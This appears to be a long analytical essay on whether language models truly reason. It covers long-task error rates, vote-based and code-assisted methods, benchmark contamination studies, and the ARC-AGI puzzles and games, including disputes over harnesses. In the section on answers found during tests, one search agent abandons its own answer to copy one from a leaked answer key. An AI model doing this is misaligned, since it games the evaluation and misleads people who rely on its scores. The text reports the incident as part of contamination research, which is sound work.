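Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the formula for another reason. They argue that most tokens are nearly certain given the text around them, and that only about 5% to 10% depend on distant context. If 90 tokens in every 1,000 are risky and the model gets 99.9% of those right, it will write 1,000 tokens without a serious mistake 91% of the time, compared with 37% if all 1,000 were equally risky. They combine other people's findings and haven't measured all the quantities together. Their argument is plausible for an essay, or for an exam answer with a few difficult decisions, but it helps much less with 1,000 swaps, where every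 step matters.

### Voting, code and symbolic methods

Software around the model can reduce errors much further. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, for one move at a time, and gave it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. For each move, the software kept asking until one answer had come up three more times than any other. It threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.

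If the model is right with probability $p$ each time, and always makes the same mistake when it's wrong, then an answer that has to lead by $k$ votes is correct with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the model would solve the whole puzzle about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, it would almost never solve it. The actual run finished without an error.

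Voting works only if the model doesn't make the same mistake every time. One move needed 18 rounds before an answer won, and the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. *LEAD* (2026) likewise found that errors in long puzzles cluster on a few hard steps, where asking again helps least. In the voting experiment, the researchers also supplied the strategy and divided up the task, which would be the hard part of many real problems.

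Running code helps more, because the computer then does the logic. In Lee's tests on the hardest level of StateBench, Opus 5.5 got 4 of 30 problems right on its own and all 30 with a code tool. GPT-6 Sol went from 0 to 27. Lee also built a system in which the language model only reads each event and ordinary software keeps track of the state. With 1,000 room swaps, this system cut Sonnet 5.5's median time from 136 seconds to 10 and its average cost by 55%. GPT-6.2 Sol went from four correct documents to five.

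Whether these methods show that transformers can reason reliably depends on how much of the work the network does. When a model writes out the steps and checks them, the network does all the reasoning, and the software only feeds each token back in, as it does for every language model. That is a direct counterexample to the claim that the design rules out long, accurate logic. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, the network still chose every move, but software kept track of the position and counted the votes. With a code tool, the network writes a program and the computer runs it. This last result is consistent with the view that transformers need outside help to be reliable, and Marcus could fairly say that he has been proposing this approach all along.

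But symbolic software is only as reliable as the input it gets from the network. In one of Lee's tests, a small model read 299 documents of 43,687 events each and made one mistake, at event 278 of one document. The software made no errors of its own, but that mistake left it with the wrong state for the remaining 43,410 positions.

Reading is much harder when the text doesn't follow a fixed format. Lee trained a model to read comments in software projects' issue trackers, where people discuss changes in ordinary language, and to predict the value the project had recorded. It was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% for a method based on how common each value was. On 150 questions about long conversations, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 94.7% by itself and 86.0% when separate software tracked the state. For the swapped rooms, by contrast, a short program that searched for a fixed text pattern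 got every document right in less than a millisecond, without a language model.

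## Whether models work out exam answers or recall them

Transformers can carry out long calculations by writing down the steps, but a right answer on an exam doesn't prove that the model did so. On the violinist question, the model may have read a forum post with the solution during training, or found the post by searching during the test. It may also have practised on hundreds of puzzles in which guests go home with one another's hats. Researchers call the first two cases contamination. People disagree about whether practising on the hat puzzles counts too, because students also prepare by practising on old papers.

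Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five types of contamination by the remedy that stops each:

| Type | What reaches the model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, in any wording | Keep the questions private |
| Derivative | The source behind the question | Write questions that need several sources |
| Temporal | The outcome that the question asks it to predict | Ask about things still unresolved when training ends |
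| Distributional | Many questions with the same pattern | Change the questions without changing the skill they test |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | Cut off the web and read the logs |

Keeping an exam private stops only the first type. For example, if examiners write a private genetics exam from published case reports, those reports may be in a model's training data. Outside coders checked 41 model reports and evaluation papers against this list, and none addressed all five types.

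### Searching for the questions

The simplest check is to look for the exam's wording in the training text. Outsiders can rarely do this, because most developers don't publish that text. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* used a search engine and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a substitute. The 2023 report found between 1% and 47% of the questions online, depending on the benchmark. In two benchmarks, models did significantly better on the questions that were online, but on MMLU it made little difference. A model doesn't remember everything in its training text, and it can often answer a question it doesn't remember.

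Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, tested a model's memory by giving it the name of a dataset and the first part of a question, then asking it to write the rest. If the continuation matched the original almost word for word, they counted the question as contaminated. The best version of their method agreed with human experts 92% to 100% of the time about whether a model had seen a dataset.

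Both checks can miss a reworded question. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model reached GPT-4's level after training on rephrased test questions that the usual overlap filters did not catch.

### Comparing public and private questions

A model that has memorised the published part of an exam should do worse on the unpublished part. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark with 30% of its cases published, checked that this comparison catches cheating by testing two systems built to exploit the published cases. One was Gemini 3.5 Flash with those cases and the experts' recommendations in its prompt, and the other was a small open model trained on those cases. Both were nearly perfect on the published cases and clearly worse on the unpublished ones.

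Ordinary models don't show this pattern on *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the public and private questions correlated at about 0.97. No model stood out as much better on the public questions, and most of the differences were smaller than the margin of error.

Private test questions may not stay private, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because, under its own rules, Anthropic would have had to keep the questions.

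The makers of Humanity's Last Exam kept a private set of questions for this comparison, which Scale AI describes as periodic. They don't appear to have published any scores on those questions, so results from the most direct test of recall on this exam are missing.

### GSM-Symbolic

Another way to detect recall is to change the questions. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset into templates with variables for the names and numbers. They then generated 50 versions of each, with conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring whole numbers. The paper also includes harder versions with one or two extra clauses, and a set with an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

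In one of these questions, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

These are the results for five of the 25 models:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
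|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Twenty-two of the 25 models scored lower when Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in GSM8K questions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. They suggest that some GSM8K questions had been in the training data. They also hypothesise that the models can't do genuine logical reasoning and instead replicate reasoning steps from their training text.

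The statistics don't clearly support even the narrower claim. Chance can move a score of 85% on 100 questions by about seven points either way, which is more than most of the drops. In their significance test, Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original questions as exact. Ivanova and two co-authors objected that a test should allow for chance in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results aren't statistically significant under such a test.

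Researchers who treat this variation as evidence against reasoning reply that they and their critics have different views of what reasoning is. In their view, someone who truly understands a question should get it right every time, whatever the people in it are called, so any variation is a sign that something is missing. Gemma 2 9B sometimes answered the original question correctly but got it wrong when the names were changed. That shows the model is unreliable, but the cause could be occasional slips rather than memory of the original answer.

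In the results table, five pairs of related models, such as Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version, have identical scores and margins of error on the altered questions. At least some of these matches are probably copying errors.

The drops in score on questions with an irrelevant clause are far too large to be chance. Training on word problems in which every number matters is a more likely explanation than memorised answers, because the same models did nearly as well as before when only the names and numbers changed. Such training is distributional contamination in the taxonomy of Angulo and colleagues.

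Later models do better on altered questions, at least on a different test. *Section 6*, online notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, discusses CharXiv Reasoning, a test of reading scientific charts. Anthropic found most of the test's question-and-answer pairs in its own training data. Every model it then tested scored higher on altered versions of the questions than on the originals. The altered versions may have been slightly easier, but a model that relied on stored answers should have lost a lot of points. Anthropic left another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, out of the card because it couldn't determine whether contamination had affected the scores.

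### The March 2026 study of MMLU

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) argue in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* that claims of superhuman performance on public benchmarks can't be taken at face value. They ran three experiments on MMLU questions with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B.

In the first experiment, they searched the web for 513 questions, nine from each of the 57 subjects. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results along with the correct answer. They flagged 13.8% of the questions. Among the broad subject areas, the rate was highest in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, at 18.1%. The 66.7% they report for philosophy is six questions out of nine.

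They estimate that contamination adds about four points to MMLU scores, but they didn't measure this. They multiplied the models' reported accuracy by the contamination rate and by a fixed factor of 0.4:

$$0.74 \times 0.138 \times 0.4 \approx 0.041$$

The second experiment used GPT-4o to rewrite 100 other questions from six subjects. One version used entirely different words. The other replaced key names with descriptions, so that "Napoleon", for example, would become "the emperor who lost at Waterloo". Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the questions with descriptions. Llama and Qwen each scored 14.6 points lower on the questions with descriptions than on the originals, while GPT-4o scored slightly higher.

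Some of this drop would happen without memorising, since working out who a description refers to is an extra step. GPT-4o, which reworded the questions, may also have changed the meaning of some, and it scored nearly nine points higher on its own rewordings than on the originals. The average drop is 7.0 points in the table by model and 11.5 in the table by subject, although both should summarise the same answers.

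The third experiment tested whether models had stored the questions. The researchers hid one wrong answer option and asked the model to restore it, and separately hid the longest word in the question. They flagged a question if the model reproduced at least half of the option's words or the exact missing word. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the questions.

That figure greatly overstates memorisation, because anyone who knows biology can fill the gap in "mitochondria are the site of cellular ___" without having seen the question. Models restored a wrong option word for word 14.2% of the time, which is more suggestive of memorisation, but some wrong options are easy to guess too. Reddy M and Karmakar didn't run the same test on newly written questions, which would have shown how often models succeed on questions they haven't seen.

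DeepSeek-R1's results seem to come from a technical fault. It scored 29.2% on four-option questions, barely above guessing, and never restored an option or word exactly, yet it got a perfect score on a recent LSAT in Ku's tests. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that R1 had stored the questions in a compressed form, but it seems more likely that their software couldn't find R1's final answers in its long chains of thought.

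They also say that all three experiments rank the subject areas in the same order, but only the first and third do. Those two found science and mathematics to be the most contaminated area, while in the second, scores fell by 19.8 points each in law and ethics and by only 5.1 in mathematics. The study is good evidence that many MMLU questions are online and that models can recall some of them closely. It doesn't establish how many points this adds to their scores, and it included none of the leading models of 2026.

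### Answers found during the test

Search agents can find exam questions online, and researchers can see in the logs when they do. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam. The agents found copies of the exam on Hugging Face while answering about 3.4% of the questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the one it had found, and switched to the one it had found.

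One agent's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on the exposed questions than on the rest, and another's was 20 points higher. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy fell by about 15 points. They also limited the search to pages from before the exam's release, and scores dropped but stayed well above those without search. So most of the gain from web search came from ordinary information, though some came from pages published after the exam. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never opened Hugging Face pages.

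Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on 149 medical questions from the exam. The agent scored 15.4% without search and 24.8% with it. It found explicit answers to three questions, which are worth two points at most, so leaked answers explain no more than about a fifth of the gain. Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated the score by up to 4%. That figure appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions and its score on the questions where its search results included no benchmark-related sites, and the two groups may not be equally hard.

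Answers to older exams are much easier to find online. The agent found answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams. On another medical test, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions. Yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it hardly needed those pages.

Developers have started to guard against leaked answers. For the September 2026 release of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked a list of sites that discuss Humanity's Last Exam (*System Card*, 2026). Another model read every transcript, and Anthropic marked an answer wrong if Claude had taken it from a page about the exam. These measures apply only to runs with tools and don't address answers the model learned in training.

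### Exams too new to memorise

The strongest evidence against recall comes from exams newer than the models' training data, since the models can't have been trained on them. For example, the large models did about as well on South Korea's November 2026 entrance exam and Ku's April 2025 LSAT as on older questions.

Success on proofs is even harder to explain by recall, because the marker reads the whole argument. Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, held after the model's training data ended, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, another page of notes on its system card.

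Even a new test may overlap with a model's training data. ArXivMath takes research-level problems each month from the abstracts of new papers. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools on the 49 problems from June 2026. Its training data also runs to June 2026, so Anthropic says it can't rule out that some of the abstracts were included.

New exams can still be subject to the other types of contamination. The poems in a Korean literature paper may have been online for decades, along with essays about them. The Korean exam also resembles previous years' papers, which models can train on. Angulo and colleagues say that earlier access counts as contamination only if it lets a system reach the score by means other than the claimed ability. By that rule, training on past papers weakens the claim that a model can reason about problems unlike any it has seen, but not the claim that it can do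 Korean school mathematics.

### How many points recall could explain

The effect of leaked questions on a score depends on how many there are and how much the leak helps. If a share $c$ of the questions leaked, and the model gets a share $b$ of those right when it would otherwise get a share $a$, its score rises by

$$c\,(b - a)$$

Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.7% with them, a gap of 7.9 points. Suppose it found leaked answers as often as Perplexity's agents did, on 3.4% of the questions, and copied every one. It would have got 56.8% of those right anyway, so the leak would add

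$$0.034 \times (1 - 0.568) \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 points, about a fifth of the gap. With the 15-point effect that Han and colleagues measured, it would add only half a point. Anthropic also blocked known sources in this test, so the true figure is probably lower.

Memorised answers could matter more. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on the exam and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.4%. If Opus 5.5 were no better than o1 at working out answers, it would need to have memorised about 58% of the answer key to reach that score:

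$$\frac{0.614 - 0.080}{1 - 0.080} \approx 0.58$$

Errors in the answer key allow a rough check for recall, because a model that had memorised the key would repeat its wrong answers. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues edited, Gemini 3 Pro matched the original key 19% of the time and GPT-5.2 14%. Some of those matches weren't recall, since not every edit changed the answer. So the models had memorised less than a fifth of the key, unless they recognised some memorised answers as wrong and rejected them.

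If Opus 5.5 had memorised 19% of the answers, it would have worked out about 52% of the remaining questions, and recall would account for about nine of its 61 points. The true figure is probably lower for the same reason, although newer models have had longer to pick up the public questions. On the Korean exam, recall of the exact questions can't account for any of the score. On older public tests such as MMLU, it may add a few points.

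The effect of training on similar questions is much harder to measure, and it probably contributes a lot to all of these scores. Even the newest exam follows a familiar format, so a perfect score on it doesn't show how well a model would do without that training.

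## Whether exam skill carries over to unfamiliar puzzles and games

Developers can train a model for an exam because they know roughly what kind of question is coming. François Chollet, who argues that enough practice can produce skill at any fixed task, designed the ARC-AGI tests so that such preparation would help as little as possible. The tests use grid puzzles and, since March 2026, small video games. Each puzzle or game has its own rules that the test-taker must work out during the test. The best models now score above 95% on all three versions of ARC-AGI, although on the games they need software that helps them retain their earlier thinking.

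### Grids with a hidden rule

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and one more grid without its partner. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then use it to draw the missing grid. Here is an invented puzzle, in which R, B and Y are red, blue and yellow squares, X is grey and a dot is empty:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
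in      out        in      out        in
R . .   . . .      . B .   . . .      R . B .
. . B   . . .      . . .   . B .      . . . .
. . .   R . B      . X .   . X .      . . X .
                   . . .   . . .      . Y . .
                                      . . . .
```

The examples suggest that coloured squares fall until they reach the bottom row or land on a grey square. In Example 2, the blue square stops on top of the grey one, which stays where it is although there is empty space below it. So in the test the red and yellow squares fall to the bottom row, and the blue one stops in the second row, just above the grey one.

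The real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and the solver gets two attempts. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), no two puzzles have the same rule, and none requires language or specialised knowledge. The puzzles use ideas such as objects, counting and basic geometry, which children usually have before they are four.

Chollet published the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. Language models did worse, taking four years to get from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to a December 2024 post by Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). The post was about o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but the test puzzles were private. Years of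 larger pretraining runs had barely raised scores, so the gain probably came mostly from training models to reason at length.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the earlier version but usually combines several rules in one puzzle. An average person needs about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for a puzzle in the earlier version. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24%. The winning team generated many practice puzzles and kept training its model on the examples in each new puzzle while solving it.

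A year later, the best score was 91.25%, from Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model Initiative in Vienna, and four teams passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Commercial models do slightly better, with GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC Prize's *Results* page.

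ARC Prize lists the human score on ARC-AGI-2 as 100%, which means that at least two people solved each puzzle. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the human score comparable with a model's is about 53%. If so, leading models passed the average person some time ago.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize describes in the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the puzzles with video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours. Depending on the game, she can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells her what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for her between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. In one game, she has to move around a maze to learn how its guards and moving patrols behave.

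Each game has several levels. Random play sometimes beats the first level, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. ARC Prize built 135 games. It published 25 and keeps 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. To check that a game was new, the designers tested whether one program could play both that game and an earlier one and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

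Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Those who did typically took about eight minutes.

The score depends on how many moves the player makes. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by their number of moves and takes the middle one as the human baseline $h$. If the model needs $a$ moves, its score for the level is

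$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Only moves count, so a model can think for as long as it likes. If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The squaring makes it nearly worthless to win by trying everything. (The report's text gives 115% as the highest score for a level, though the formula as printed allows 132%.)

Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the model finishes the first $k$, the score is

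$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 moves, and a model finishes only the first four, in 20, 25, 40 and 40 moves. Its level scores are 100%, 64%, 25%, 25% and 0%. Weighting the levels from 1 to 5 gives 4.03 out of 15, or 27%. The first term in the formula caps the game's score at 10 out of 15, so the model can't make up for the missing level by playing the others very fast. The total score is the average over all games.

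The baseline was originally the second-best player's result. ARC Prize changed it in April 2026, explaining in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that one unusually efficient run should no longer set the standard.

In a LessWrong post, *momom2's shortform*, momom2 argues that the scoring also flatters people, because they score 100% by definition and the squaring punishes anyone slightly less efficient. The complaint has merit. If three people finish a level in 10, 20 and 40 moves, the fastest gets the capped 115%, the middle one gets 100% and the slowest gets 25%, an average of 80%. People who give up get nothing. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. By that estimate, a model that scores 50% plays about as well as an average person,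 and one that scores 100% plays much better.

### The first scores and the forgetful harness

Ordinary people finish these games in minutes, but at launch the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, though it got 46.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. The skills that let it answer nearly half of that exam's expert questions didn't help it much with the games.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the ARC Prize team's study of 160 games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The models often noticed what a single move did but failed to work out how the whole game worked, and they mistook new games for ones they already knew. GPT-5.5 scored about 0.4%, although it had scored 446.5 out of 450 on South Korea's university entrance exam.

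By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and OpenAI traced part of the remaining failure to ARC Prize's harness, the software between the model and the game. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning but kept its earlier moves and short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. So the model had to work out the game again at every move, with less and less of the history available.

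OpenAI changed two settings that it already uses in its products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. Losing earlier information had therefore lowered the score a great deal, but even with both settings Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

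OpenAI's result forced ARC Prize to decide which kinds of help to allow. Early experiments had shown how much a harness built for particular games can distort the score. With one such harness, from researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objected to software written for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings available to every customer fair if testers report them along with the cost.

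### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 private games reserved for commercial models and published results for two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
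| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. The run with the adapter scored 99.9% and cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the standard run scored 62.7% and cost $26,098. People earned about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

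Supporters of the standard harness argue that it is a worthwhile test because every model gets the same simple interface and has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. With the adapter, outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning the model relies on, so they know less about what produced the score. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW also objects to crediting the model with a result that belongs to an assembled system.

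OpenAI, however, says that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and that customers use them this way. The human players also kept their memories, and a person who had to forget everything after each move except what they had written on a card would probably do badly too.

The adapter is easier to defend as part of the reasoner than the Duke harness, because it contains no knowledge about the games, while researchers built their understanding of particular games into the harness. The adapter gives the model back its earlier thinking, much as any chain of thought does, and the model still has to discover the rules and choose the moves. The standard score is still useful as a measure of how well a model takes notes to make up for losing its earlier thinking.

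TNW emphasizes the last row of the table. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scores 96.7% with the adapter, far more than it gets at maximum effort without it. A model with its private reasoning switched off can still reason in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps, so this score doesn't show that the software does the thinking. That would also explain why "none" beats "low" in the standard column, since at low effort the model may reason in private and then lose that reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't say whether this is the reason.

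With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, a very large improvement on the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored two months earlier. Many news stories compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but the 99.9% came from a different harness.

The gap between harnesses had narrowed for some models by December 2026. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with it and 49.8% without. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize's results page lists it at 97.7%, probably with an adapter, since the page's figures for Astra and Argon match their adapter runs. Fable 5.2's two scores are therefore about 16 points apart, compared with 37 for the first Astra.

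### How Astra played

ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more moves than people. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now says that leading models almost always either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

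Astra could reason for any length of time before each move, while the human testers had about 20 minutes per game, so its lower move count doesn't mean it did less thinking. But the comparison does show that Astra needed little experience of a game to learn it, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. It wrote down positions, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in order. Another note lists the coordinates to click for each control. In a different game, it recorded the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. Such notes help keep track of a long game, as writing down the order does in the cup problem. ARC Prize calls them symbolic world models. They are evidence that the model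 kept an explicit account of the rules, although notes alone don't prove that it chose its moves by following those rules.

ARC Prize also tried Astra with a harness that let it run code. In the maze with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat and predict the patrols, then checked the predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

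### The "AGI era"

OpenAI cited the 99.9% when it announced that the AGI era had begun. ARC Prize called Astra a step-function change in capabilities but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, who co-founded the organisation with Chollet, said there wasn't enough evidence yet.

Their main reason is that the test is narrow. The games follow fixed rules, have definite goals and fit on a small grid, while the real world is more complicated and often has no defined goal. ARC Prize had also warned at launch that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI, so it can't fairly be accused of changing its standard afterward, as critics of AI sometimes are. In its own report, though, ARC Prize said that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching human efficiency on games it was seeing for the first time, and Astra with the adapter has done that.

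TNW also reports that OpenAI's figure changed from 98.6% in the draft journalists received before the launch to 99.99% in the published post. Fortune compared saved copies of the post and found that OpenAI had altered five other scores after publication. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call it "benchmaxxing" when companies rerun tests under different conditions until the score improves. This matters little for ARC-AGI-3, because all six adapter runs scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the choice of harness made a much bigger difference.

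### What a high score proves

ARC Prize kept its test puzzles private so that no model could memorise the answers, but this doesn't protect the test if developers can produce millions of similar puzzles. A model can write puzzles in the ARC style, try to solve them, check the solutions by computer and train on the successful attempts. After enough rounds, a private puzzle is likely to resemble something the model has practised, leaving it little to work out.

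Chollet and colleagues think something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. Their best evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave each grid as rows of numbers from 0 to 9 and never mentioned ARC or colours, yet the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as in ARC puzzles. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much this helped.

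They conclude more broadly that today's reasoning models do well where their training covers the subject and a computer can check the answers, and they argue that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. The contrast seems too strong, since people also reason better about subjects they know, but the claim about models fits their record quite well. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, at 96.5% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. A model can lose nearly all of its skill when it moves from puzzles to games built on the same basic ideas, though harness settings may account for some of the difference.

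Very small systems can also do well on the grid puzzles. The IT company Cognizant trained a transformer with 75 million parameters on only ARC data. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, with two attempts at each. o3 scored about the same in December 2024 on a different set of puzzles. Training and testing the small model took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. The model preserves the two-dimensional layout of the grids, trains on altered copies of the examples and ranks several candidate answers before choosing.

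Cognizant's small model can't read a sentence, so a score of 76% on ARC-AGI-1 can't by itself establish general intelligence. OpenAI built o3 for many purposes, though, whereas Cognizant built its model for one, so o3 may have earned its score differently. The small model also did much worse on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, solving about 17%. But those puzzles seem to be only a temporary obstacle for small models. By December 2026, another model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, had reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal.

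Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a system with 76,000 parameters that starts from random values on every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. Chollet measures intelligence by how much a system learns from little data, so by his measure this result is more impressive than a higher score from a model trained on trillions of tokens.

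AlexNot goes further and uses no neural network. Case and Danger wrote it to find out how far explicit rules can get, and describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. For each puzzle, it changes candidate programs and keeps the better ones, searching for the program that compresses the examples best. In the invented puzzle above, AlexNot would choose "coloured squares fall until something blocks them" because it explains both examples and is shorter than a list of where every square ends up. Handwritten pattern-matchers for ideas such as objects and symmetry guide the search.

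AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time on each. That roughly matches the third-place score in the 2025 competition, where the winning system cost more than 5,000 times as much per puzzle. AlexNot and the winning system together scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, so they evidently solve somewhat different puzzles. Case and Danger also adapted AlexNot to recover equations from measurements in physics, the life sciences and business.

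AlexNot finds a new rule for each puzzle from a few examples, which is the skill the test is supposed to measure, and it does so without training on many similar puzzles. But nobody would call it generally intelligent. Case and Danger say that Chollet's test was always meant to detect the bare minimum of fluid intelligence. They compare it with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits used as a beginner's test for image recognition. If they are right, a very low score on the first version of Chollet's test is more informative than a very high one.

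The games are harder to pass with a narrow system, but specialised software has done fairly well on them too. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of the 2026 competition with 72.56%, which is above Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness, though on a separate set of private games. Every winning entry can run offline. ARC Prize excludes systems built for the games from its official leaderboard because their scores partly measure the ingenuity of the people who built them.

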